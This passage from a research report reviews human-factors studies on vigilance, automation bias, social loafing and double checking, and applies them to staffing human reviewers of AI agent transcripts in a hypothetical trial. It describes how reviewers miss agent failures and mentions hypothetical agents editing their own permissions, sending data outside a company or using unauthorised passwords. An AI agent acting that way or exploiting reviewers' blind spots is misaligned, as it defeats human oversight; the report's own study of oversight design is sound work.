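People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues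 (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices.

Mind wandering may explain much of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do 1,420 searches each for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person was thinking about the task or something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of their analyses. These results rely on people judging their own state of mind. The participants were also working at home for £12, so a professional reviewer's mind might wander less.

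Telling people after each image whether they were right can make the effect worse, because it teaches them how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and of abnormal blood cells in which people became more cautious about reporting rare targets only when they received feedback. Reviewers in a real trial seldom learn what they missed, which might make them less cautious. But the effect can occur without feedback. Dewis and colleagues gave none, and their participants still missed more of the targets when they were rare.

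### Planting known failures

One remedy is to plant problems so that they are less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches in later work, and only this kind helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, though it also increased false alarms. They had people search 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and interrupted the search with ten blocks of 40 images. Half the images in those blocks contained a target, and people received feedback on them. However, Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the effect of such a block wears off within a few dozen images.

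In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the planted targets through the work instead. Their first experiment added 50 planted targets to every 250 real searches, and people found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In two later experiments, with one planted target for every three real searches, detection rose from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%. Feedback on the planted targets improved accuracy but wasn't essential. People seem to have improved mainly because they came to expect targets.

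If the invented trial used the lower rate, one planted run for every five real ones, and detection rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, it would gain 0.6 to 0.8 catches. Reviewers would spend 50 hours reading the 200 extra runs. People in the first experiment also took about 8% longer over images with no target, and the same slowdown would add about 20 hours. Each extra catch would therefore take very roughly 90 to 120 hours, compared with 238 hours with a highly dependent second reader. But making 200 convincing failures, at half an hour each, would take another 100 hours, which would eliminate the advantage over the second reader.

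A worse problem is that planting one kind of target may not help people find another. Becker and colleagues had people search for either of two letters, T or O. When all the planted targets were one letter, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted more often. Organisers can plant only the failures they have thought of, so a reviewer who has seen forty planted data leaks may be very good at spotting data leaks but no better at noticing an agent that edits its own permissions.

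Chen and Howe tested fairly directly whether to spend money on planted cases or on a second reader. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and the time saved was spent on images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial but decided against recommending one.

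Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, so a modest advantage for either arrangement could have gone unnoticed. The workloads also matched only in the number of images. In the first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear in the planted-target arrangement and 13.5 seconds under double reading.

It is still worth planting a few failures to measure the detection rate, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Measuring the rate takes far fewer planted failures than changing what reviewers expect, though the result applies only to failures like the planted ones.

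### Leaving it to the machine

People come to trust reliable automation and check it less, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally failed. People caught 33% of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. When watching the engine gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

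Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of the field that complacency appears when other work competes for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not cure it. A single monitor should therefore not answer email or write up the previous run while watching an agent. An agent that behaves well in 99% of its runs is steady enough to encourage complacency.

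Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. Skitka describes an experiment on it in *Automation*, a report for NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier. In the experiment, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

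The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong directions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct information was on the screen.

Participants underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which looks like diffusion of responsibility between a person and a machine. But Skitka asked them afterwards, so some may have been explaining their mistakes rather than reporting what caused them.

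Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because it helped on the many events it got right. An automated monitor that flags suspicious runs could have a similar effect, with reviewers catching more problems overall but missing more among the runs it doesn't flag. That would weaken the check on 50 unflagged runs, which assumed that reviewers read them as carefully as any others. Hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has reached one is an easy precaution. So is hiding the agent's own summary, which resembles the aid's directions more closely than anything else in a transcript.

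### How far a pointer resembles an agent

Some researchers doubt that the vigilance decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss Hancock's argument that experimenters create it by forcing people to do monitoring they would never choose. They reply that drivers of automated cars and military observers also get worse over time in realistic settings. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall, and suggest that higher stakes may help. They report that people do better when they control the pace, which transcript readers can do but live monitors can't.

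Live monitoring of an agent, like these experiments, involves long waits, rare problems and a machine that is usually right. But a pointer's skipped step needs no interpretation, whereas a reviewer has to interpret an agent's actions, because the same file deletion may be routine in one task and a serious breach in another. Meaningful material might hold a reviewer's interest better than a pointer does, but it also gives the reviewer more ways to explain a problem away. Most of the participants were students who had learned the task that day. An experienced engineer would recognise more of what an agent does, but might also skim more of it. The largest difference is in length, since most of these searches took seconds and none tested a reader's memory over a long record.

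## Laboratory experiments on two people sharing a check

Skitka and Mosier tested whether adding a second person would help catch failures that one person misses. They used the flight simulation and fallible automated aid that had misled students working alone, and compared 48 single operators with 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot steered with a joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both crew members that they were responsible for monitoring.

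Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong directions. Having a second person did not significantly change either number. If one person working alone misses about 1.85 events, and two people's misses are independent, both would miss the same event only about 0.6 times out of six. With 48 crews, an improvement that large should have been easy to detect, but an improvement of half an event could have gone undetected.

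Skitka counted errors but not how often each person looked at the gauges. The crews may have checked less, or both members may have made the same errors, since they saw the same announcements from the same aid.

Training did reduce how often students followed wrong directions from the aid. Students told only that they could check the directions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones, those told that they must check followed 3.31, and those taught about the two typical errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Teaching students about the errors had no effect on missed events, though, and showing the word "Verify" beside each direction had no effect on either error. Explaining to reviewers how an agent's summary can mislead them costs far less than hiring a second reviewer, but it may not help them notice problems that the summary leaves out.

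### Partners who check less

Cymek and colleagues measured checking directly. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They did sums to order chemicals, and opened and closed valves to change the coolant. Meanwhile, an automated system announced the state of one reaction chamber after another and the system's next action. To check an announcement fully, a participant had to click on two readings, the first within five seconds.

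Every participant did the sums and valves alone. Some believed that a partner at the next workstation was also checking the automation, and that a failure found by either would count for both. The workstations were not connected, and the experimenters combined the partners' records afterwards.

Out of 144 announcements, people working alone fully checked 112.3 on average. People with a partner each checked 84.6, and the two partners together covered 125. During the session, people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the gap between them widened. Pairs had a clear lead over people working alone only in about the first eight minutes.

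If two people had each checked as often as the single operators did, and had chosen what to check independently, together they would have covered about 137 announcements, 25 more than one person. The actual pairs achieved about half of that gain.

Even the smaller gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The data are too imprecise to show whether sharing the task made the system more reliable, though Cymek and colleagues concluded that it had not. A rough 95% interval, calculated from their published test, runs from 6 fewer checks than one person to 31 more, which includes both no gain and the full gain of 25. The study had 36 participants, which would make only about nine pairs if the groups were equal. The finding that individuals checked less when sharing the task is better supported (p = 0.03).

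The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment could not measure how many failures people catch. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two similar experiments that did. People who had a partner and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person working alone.

If misses are independent, a 25% loss in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of a second person only when someone working alone finds at least 89% of the failures. If people working alone found fewer than that, either the partners tended to miss the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect the gain. In the invented trial, the same loss would lower each reviewer's detection rate from 70% to 52.5%. A pair would then catch 7.7 of the ten serious actions if their misses were independent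 but 6.5 if they were highly dependent, compared with 7 for one reviewer working alone.

### Why a partner lowers effort

The theory goes back to Darley and Latané's staged-seizure experiment, after which they argued that bystanders share both the duty to help and the blame for not helping. Latané, Williams and Harkins later found that people put less effort into shouting when they did it in groups, and the same happens with mental work. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

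Karau and Williams combined the research on loafing in a 1993 meta-analysis. In their account, people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect it to help produce a result they value. Loafing is therefore worse when nobody can tell who did what, when a colleague seems likely to do well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. Paired review always duplicates work, but organisers have more control over whether they measure each reviewer's work and what each reviewer knows about the other.

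Expecting a partner to do badly can also make people work harder to make up for it, which psychologists call social compensation. A reviewer with an unreliable colleague may therefore be more careful than one with an excellent colleague.

### Measuring each person's work

If loafing depends on anonymity, measuring individual work should reduce it. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups: some worked alone, some had a partner, and some had a partner and knew they would receive feedback on their own monitoring. People with a partner and no feedback checked the automation less than the other two groups and were more likely than people working alone to miss unexpected failures. Expecting feedback reduced both problems.

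The effect was stronger in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. People who had a partner but expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures. As pairs, they did better than one person. This is the best laboratory evidence that any remedy for loafing works, because the experimenters assigned people to the same shared task with or without the prospect of feedback.

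To copy this in an agent trial, the organisers need to measure each reviewer's work. The plant software recorded which readings each person opened, and review software could record which tool calls each reviewer opened. Planted failures would measure detection more directly, if the organisers scored each member of a pair separately. Feedback after every image can teach people how rare failures are, but participants in the 2018 experiments expected feedback only at the end, so it could not have this effect.

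Asking reviewers how hard they are working is a poor substitute for measuring how much they check. In the 2016 plant experiment, people with partners checked a quarter less than people working alone but reported no significant difference in motivation.

### Checking one after the other

Transcript reviewers don't have to work at the same time, so experiments in which people check one after the other fit their work better. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people check documents for errors. According to Cymek's summary of the results, people who worked after a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but people who worked after a less reliable one did not.

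A colleague's actual mistakes may affect how well people check more than the colleague's reputation does. Cymek describes experiments by Bertović (2016) in which people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks and other flaws. Those who expected someone to repeat their inspection found as many flaws as those working alone. In another experiment, some people were told that the inspector before them was highly experienced. That inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, and people who were told about the inspector's experience found as many flaws as those who were not.

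Cymek and Manzey (2022) again used a simulated chemical plant, where people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second checker could not see the first checker's findings, neither partner reduced their effort. When the second checker could see the findings of a colleague who made almost no errors, they checked much less and missed more defects. They did not use the time saved to work harder on the task that was theirs alone. The first checker did not reduce their effort, perhaps because somebody would see the results. In both experiments, the pair still found more defects than one person.

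Cymek's two 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E and had to ignore Fs. The images were blurred except in a small window around the mouse pointer, so the software could record where each person looked. Only 10% of the 320 images contained an E. A frame round the images changed colour to hurry people, but nobody had to stop searching.

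The first experiment was blinded. It compared 20 people working alone with 19 who believed they were making the first inspection and 21 who believed they were making the second. Neither position led to loafing. Cymek again combined the results of people on unconnected computers:

| | One person | Blinded pair |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 40% | 71% |
| Image area inspected | 89% | 98% |
| Search time per image | 8.0 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
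| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The pair found about 11 more targets than one person did, with between one and two more false alarms. Their combined search time per target was only slightly longer, at about 190 seconds compared with 180 for one person. Relative to the added search time and false alarms, the second person found many more extra targets than the second reader does in the invented trial, mainly because one person missed 60% of the targets here, which left many for the second to find.

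The partners' misses were also nearly independent. Working alone, they found 50% and 46% of the targets, so together they would have found 73% if their misses were fully independent. They actually found 71%, which implies a dependence of roughly 7%, far below the 50% used for cautious planning. Strangers searching for randomly placed letters have little reason to overlook the same ones, unlike two reviewers who share a vague definition of "out of scope".

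The experiment had no group in which one person searched for twice as long, so some of the pair's advantage may have come from the extra time rather than the second person. This matters for staffing because the same money could pay for either a second reader or more time for the first.

### When the second person can see the findings

In the unblinded experiment, with 19 people in each group, those making the second inspection saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked, to imitate a good colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

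Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Much of that difference may have come from extra effort by the first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks. The second inspection was not clearly worse than solo work, so by the strict definition this was not loafing.

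People making the second inspection found 34% of the nine unmarked targets, people working alone found 36%, and people making the first inspection found 44%. Together, the two inspectors in a pair found 67%, close to the 70% that blinded pairs found in the same part of their session. Cymek concluded that neither method was clearly better.

But the experiment only partly imitates a real unblinded pair. The 67% combines one person's real findings with those of someone following a script, and the real partner was much less reliable than the scripted one. Cymek suggests that people who saw a colleague miss half the targets might work harder to compensate. The script also contained no false alarms, so the experiment could not show the main advantage of open review, which is that the second person can correct the first one's false alarms.

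The one clear change in judgement was among people making the second inspection, who raised an average of 0.42 false alarms, compared with 1.58 for people working alone and 3.84 for people making the first inspection. They apparently became reluctant to mark anything their partner had left unmarked. In an agent trial, a reviewer with the same reluctance might notice a strange command, see that a trusted colleague had passed the run, and decide that the command was probably fine.

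People making the second inspection also seemed partly aware that they were putting in less effort. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, they gave an average agreement of 5.2, compared with 6.1 among people making the first inspection. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If people consciously choose to do less, organisers may be able to change this by explaining what the second inspection is for.

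Cymek suspects that loafing was weaker here than in the 2022 plant experiment because the workload was lighter. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their materials and in how they displayed the earlier findings. In the plant experiment, a warning indicated only that something was wrong with a chemical, while here marks on the images showed exactly where to look. Cymek had expected such marks to make it easier to skip the rest of the image, but people making the second inspection still uncovered 87% of it on average.

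### Looking without noticing

People can uncover an image without paying attention to it. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and the other half checked boards that an industrial robot had supposedly already inspected and marked. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then five defects went unmarked.

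Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups spent about the same time and inspected about the same area, and both reported working hard. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse as usual but took in less of what it uncovered.

The evidence is limited, since the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. The experiment also cannot separate loafing from automation bias, because the students with a robot partner could rely on its marks. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a second reviewer by reading time alone. A reviewer can go through every line of a transcript at a reasonable pace and still miss what an automated monitor missed. Planting failures that the monitor does not flag would reveal this.

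### Which conditions make the difference

| Experiment | How partners checked | Other tasks | Individual effort | Pair against one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Together | Yes | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Cymek and colleagues | At the same time | Yes | Lower | More checks, but not significantly |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, team result only | At the same time | Yes | Lower | No better |
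| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, individual feedback expected | At the same time | Yes | Similar | Better |
| Cymek and Manzey, blinded | In sequence | Yes | Similar | Better |
| Cymek and Manzey, unblinded | In sequence | Yes | Lower for the second person | Better |
| Cymek, blinded | In sequence | No | Similar | Better |
| Cymek, unblinded | In sequence | No | No significant difference from working alone | Better |

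Checking in sequence has the better record in the table, but the sequence itself may not be the reason, because in every experiment where partners worked at the same time, they also had other tasks. None of these studies tested two people whose only task was to watch, which is how paired live monitoring of an agent should work. Competing tasks do not always cause loafing, since blinded partners in the 2022 plant experiment had other tasks and kept up their effort.

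The evidence for blinding is also less direct than the evidence for individual feedback, because Cymek and Manzey compared blinded and unblinded checking across separate experiments, as did Cymek in 2024. Blinding prevented a large loss of effort in the plant task but made little difference to what pairs found in the images. It is easy to add to transcript review, because the software only has to hide one reviewer's notes until the other has finished. The main drawback is that somebody must then compare two sets of findings.

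Most of these sessions lasted about an hour, and the partners were strangers who could not talk. Colleagues in a four-week trial would have time to learn who is thorough, and knowing this encouraged loafing in the sequential experiments. They would also learn from each other's mistakes, which might discourage it. Experience may also matter. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), a simulation with nurses, found that a second check helped experienced nurses but not those early in their careers.

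These experiments are much better evidence about loafing than about diffusion of responsibility. Someone who spotted a wrong reading or a letter E only had to click on it, without contradicting a colleague or delaying an expensive launch. A reviewer who finds that an agent has exceeded its authority may have to stop the trial and defend that decision to the people who built the agent. The click counts and search times can't show whether having a partner makes it easier to stop a trial or gives each person a reason to leave it to the other.

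## Studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents

Few studies have looked at people checking the work of AI agents, and nearly all of them involve one person checking one agent. None of the studies in this section varies the number of reviewers, the length of a session or the share of runs reviewed, so we can't use them to rank the four staffing models. But they give a better idea of how many problems one reviewer finds than studies of mammograms or chemical plants do, and that number is the starting point for every calculation about pairs, shifts and samples.

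### What people miss in a step-by-step record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. The system shows the agent's plan and lists every action, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

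In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site and ten of twelve to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

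In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, although the basket showed only two. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. That participant had no colleague to leave the problem to, so reviewers can let a warning sign pass even without diffusion of responsibility.

A more careful reader could often have found evidence of an agent's error in the record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, so a reviewer who reads only the last few steps will often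 see the failure but not the error that caused it.

All those runs had failed, so they don't show how many sound runs contain similar contradictions, which a reviewer might raise as false alarms. Wang and colleagues also left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass, but organisers of a trial can't leave out long runs.

### Better displays, same errors

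In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarizing finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
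| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. The participants' reasons are more informative than those differences. Six of the twelve accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because it shows that the agent visited the right website but doesn't show that it misread the page.

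The third study combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the old display (35 of 48) and 77% with the new one (37 of 48). The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct verdicts came from fewer false alarms.

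People found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271 on the wrong answers they caught, but the study was too small to rule out that the display made no difference. Across all answers, it saved only 5% of the time, which would save about 12 of the 250 hours in the invented trial.

Confidence also rose, and it rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, from an average of 3.6 out of 7 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one. The researchers had written the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect that the ticks made people more confident, which would give reviewers less reason to ask for a second opinion on a wrong verdict.

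Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not reduce their workload. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. They had to check the assistant's explanation as well as understand the code. They weren't reviewing agents, but a reviewer who reads a transcript alongside an AI summary has much the same two tasks.

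### Confident about silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared coding errors that tests catch with errors that they miss. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

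People readily spotted the visible failures, as expected, since the code had to pass the tests before they handed it in. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

After 34 of the 43 misses, people rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second). If organisers sent a run to a second reader only when the first felt unsure, the second reader would never see most of these misses.

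Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, not for comparing different people. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. A rating that is unusually low for a particular reviewer might therefore justify a second reading.

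Time and activity are harder to interpret. People spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but the longer time includes the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time they spent on defects they fixed, compared with 43% for those they missed, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that scores reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore give high scores to people who are active but not careful.

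Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to each silent defect:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Looked for a different, plausible problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

Reviewers in an agent trial have to flag problems but not repair them, so the fairer figure for comparison is the 32 defects (45%) that people recognised.

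Most of the misses came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges but silently ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not. For a trial, "check the transcript" is therefore a weaker instruction than "find the step where the agent got permission for this payment," which specifies the evidence to look for.

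Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents, which made no detectable difference. The 6 beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the 7 advanced programmers 57%. Two beginners whose misses were independent would together fix about 31%, well short of one advanced programmer. The groups are small, but the results suggest paying for one advanced programmer before a second beginner.

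The defects also varied in difficulty, with people fixing 8% of those in the hardest task and 75% of those in the easiest. Two independent reviewers with those rates would together catch about 15% of the hard defects and 94% of the easy ones. The earlier example of blatant and subtle actions assumed the same pattern.

Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds but recognised more defects in the second. A scored practice round before a trial might therefore be worthwhile, although differences between the rounds other than learning could explain some or all of the improvement.

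People's vigilance seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is only weak evidence, though it fits Chen and Howe's point that blocks of planted cases soon lose their effect.

### How developers decide what to check

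For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits on the agent beforehand, planned the work with it, and reviewed the results afterwards, but they rarely watched it while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not hold for runs that last hours.

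The developers relied on shortcuts even when they reviewed the agent's work. Many read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they knew too little to judge its work, such as when it involved an unfamiliar programming library. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when their answers agreed.

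Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. Their defense is reasonable for a developer with a deadline, who can also read more closely when mistakes would matter more. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment came with passing tests, so a reviewer relying on the second of these shortcuts would have missed them all.

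Two reviewers who take the same shortcuts are also more likely to miss the same errors. To avoid this, one of them could write a new test from the task's requirements before reading the agent's code.

Many organisations reduce the problem by keeping runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had built 86 agents in full or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% said they used human checking.

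The survey shows that human checking was common among these teams in 2025, but it doesn't show how much the checkers missed. Copying the teams' short runs in a trial, for example by pausing the agent every 10 steps, would keep the records manageable for reviewers. But if customers will let the agent run for 200 steps, the trial would provide little evidence about errors that build up over a long run.

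### Choosing which work a person sees

Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a language model score each output. They then sent experts the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

How much reviewing such a rule requires depends on the agent. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 systems answer 750 questions about patient records and state their confidence in each answer. The rule accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. The share of cases that end up right is then

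c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that come out right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review in the first half, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required a person to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. In the invented trial, reviewing the same shares of runs at 15 minutes each would take 98 hours for GPT-5.4 and 74 for Sonnet 5.

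No clinician actually reviewed anything, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would come out right. They also calculated how far that figure could fall before each system missed the target, and the limit was about 81% for GPT-5.4 and 68% for Sonnet 5. At 70%, only 3 of the 15 systems that had met the target would still meet it. (This figure is not a detection rate, since many of the answers sent for review are right already.)

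Selecting runs for review by the agent's stated confidence works better for finding honest mistakes than for finding out-of-scope actions. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong company may still report full confidence that it has finished the job. To find such actions, a trial needs to select runs by what the agent did, such as sending data outside the company.

### Using these rates in a trial

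People caught 54% of the wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study and recognised 45% of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. At those rates, a single reader in the invented trial would catch about 5 of the 10 serious actions instead of 7. A second reader would then help slightly more. At high dependence, the second reader would add about 1.2 catches instead of 1.05, and each added catch would take roughly 200 hours instead of 238.

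Even these rates may be too high for a real trial, because people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Half the answers in one study and two-thirds of the programs in the other were faulty, compared with 1 run in 100 in the invented trial. The planted defects also made some participants suspicious. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap and check more carefully.

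However, the participants were ordinary users with little at stake, and those in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Trained reviewers with a written definition of a serious problem and three times as long might well do better. Participants in both experiments judged whether work was correct, whereas a trial reviewer may need to notice that an agent did correct work by using a password it had no permission to use.

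The sessions were too short to reveal much about fatigue. Sessions in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies lasted an hour, and the improvement between rounds in the coding experiment would have hidden any fatigue. The results therefore don't show whether a reviewer needs relief after 30 minutes or two hours.

The agents in these studies are also dated. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used runs by GPT-4o and then GPT-5, and the coding tasks were far smaller than those current agents do. Better agents fail less often and work for longer, so reviewers have fewer errors to find in longer records, and both changes probably make each remaining error harder to catch.

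Organisers can measure their own reviewers instead of borrowing these rates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a limit on each reviewer's workload and a test that uses real past cases. Someone with ample time decides the right verdict on each case, and the organisers then count how many problems reviewers catch at their normal workload. Organisers could give some of those cases to one reviewer and others to two, and place some early in a shift and others late, which would provide the comparisons that these studies lack.

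## Trials that compared ways of monitoring clinical research

Medical researchers have randomly assigned hospitals to more or less checking and then counted the errors that remained, a kind of comparison that agent trials lack.

A sponsor (a company or university) runs a drug trial, usually at many sites (the hospitals and clinics that treat the patients). Site staff copy information from each patient's medical file onto report forms, which the sponsor analyses. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes monitoring as periodic review of a trial's processes, data and documents by people who take no other part in the site's work. A clinical monitor resembles a transcript reviewer because doctors and nurses watch the patients, and the monitor later checks what they wrote down.

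On a site visit, a monitor reads consent forms, inspects the pharmacy and checks report forms against patient files (source data verification). In central monitoring, staff at the sponsor's office search the incoming data for anything odd, such as late forms or a site that reports suspiciously few serious adverse events (deaths, hospital stays and similar harms). Many trials also have an independent committee that reviews the results so far and can recommend stopping the trial.

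Site visits became standard in the 1990s, after several cases of data fraud and an international guideline, ICH E6, which stated that "in general there is a need for on-site monitoring". The current edition, ICH E6(R3) (2025), is more flexible. Sponsors should identify which data and procedures matter most for patients' safety and reliable results, and fit the type and amount of monitoring to the risks. Many sponsors had already moved that way. *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) surveyed academic trials units in the UK and found that 36 of the 37 that answered the question used central monitoring to guide or supplement their visits.

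### Full and reduced checking

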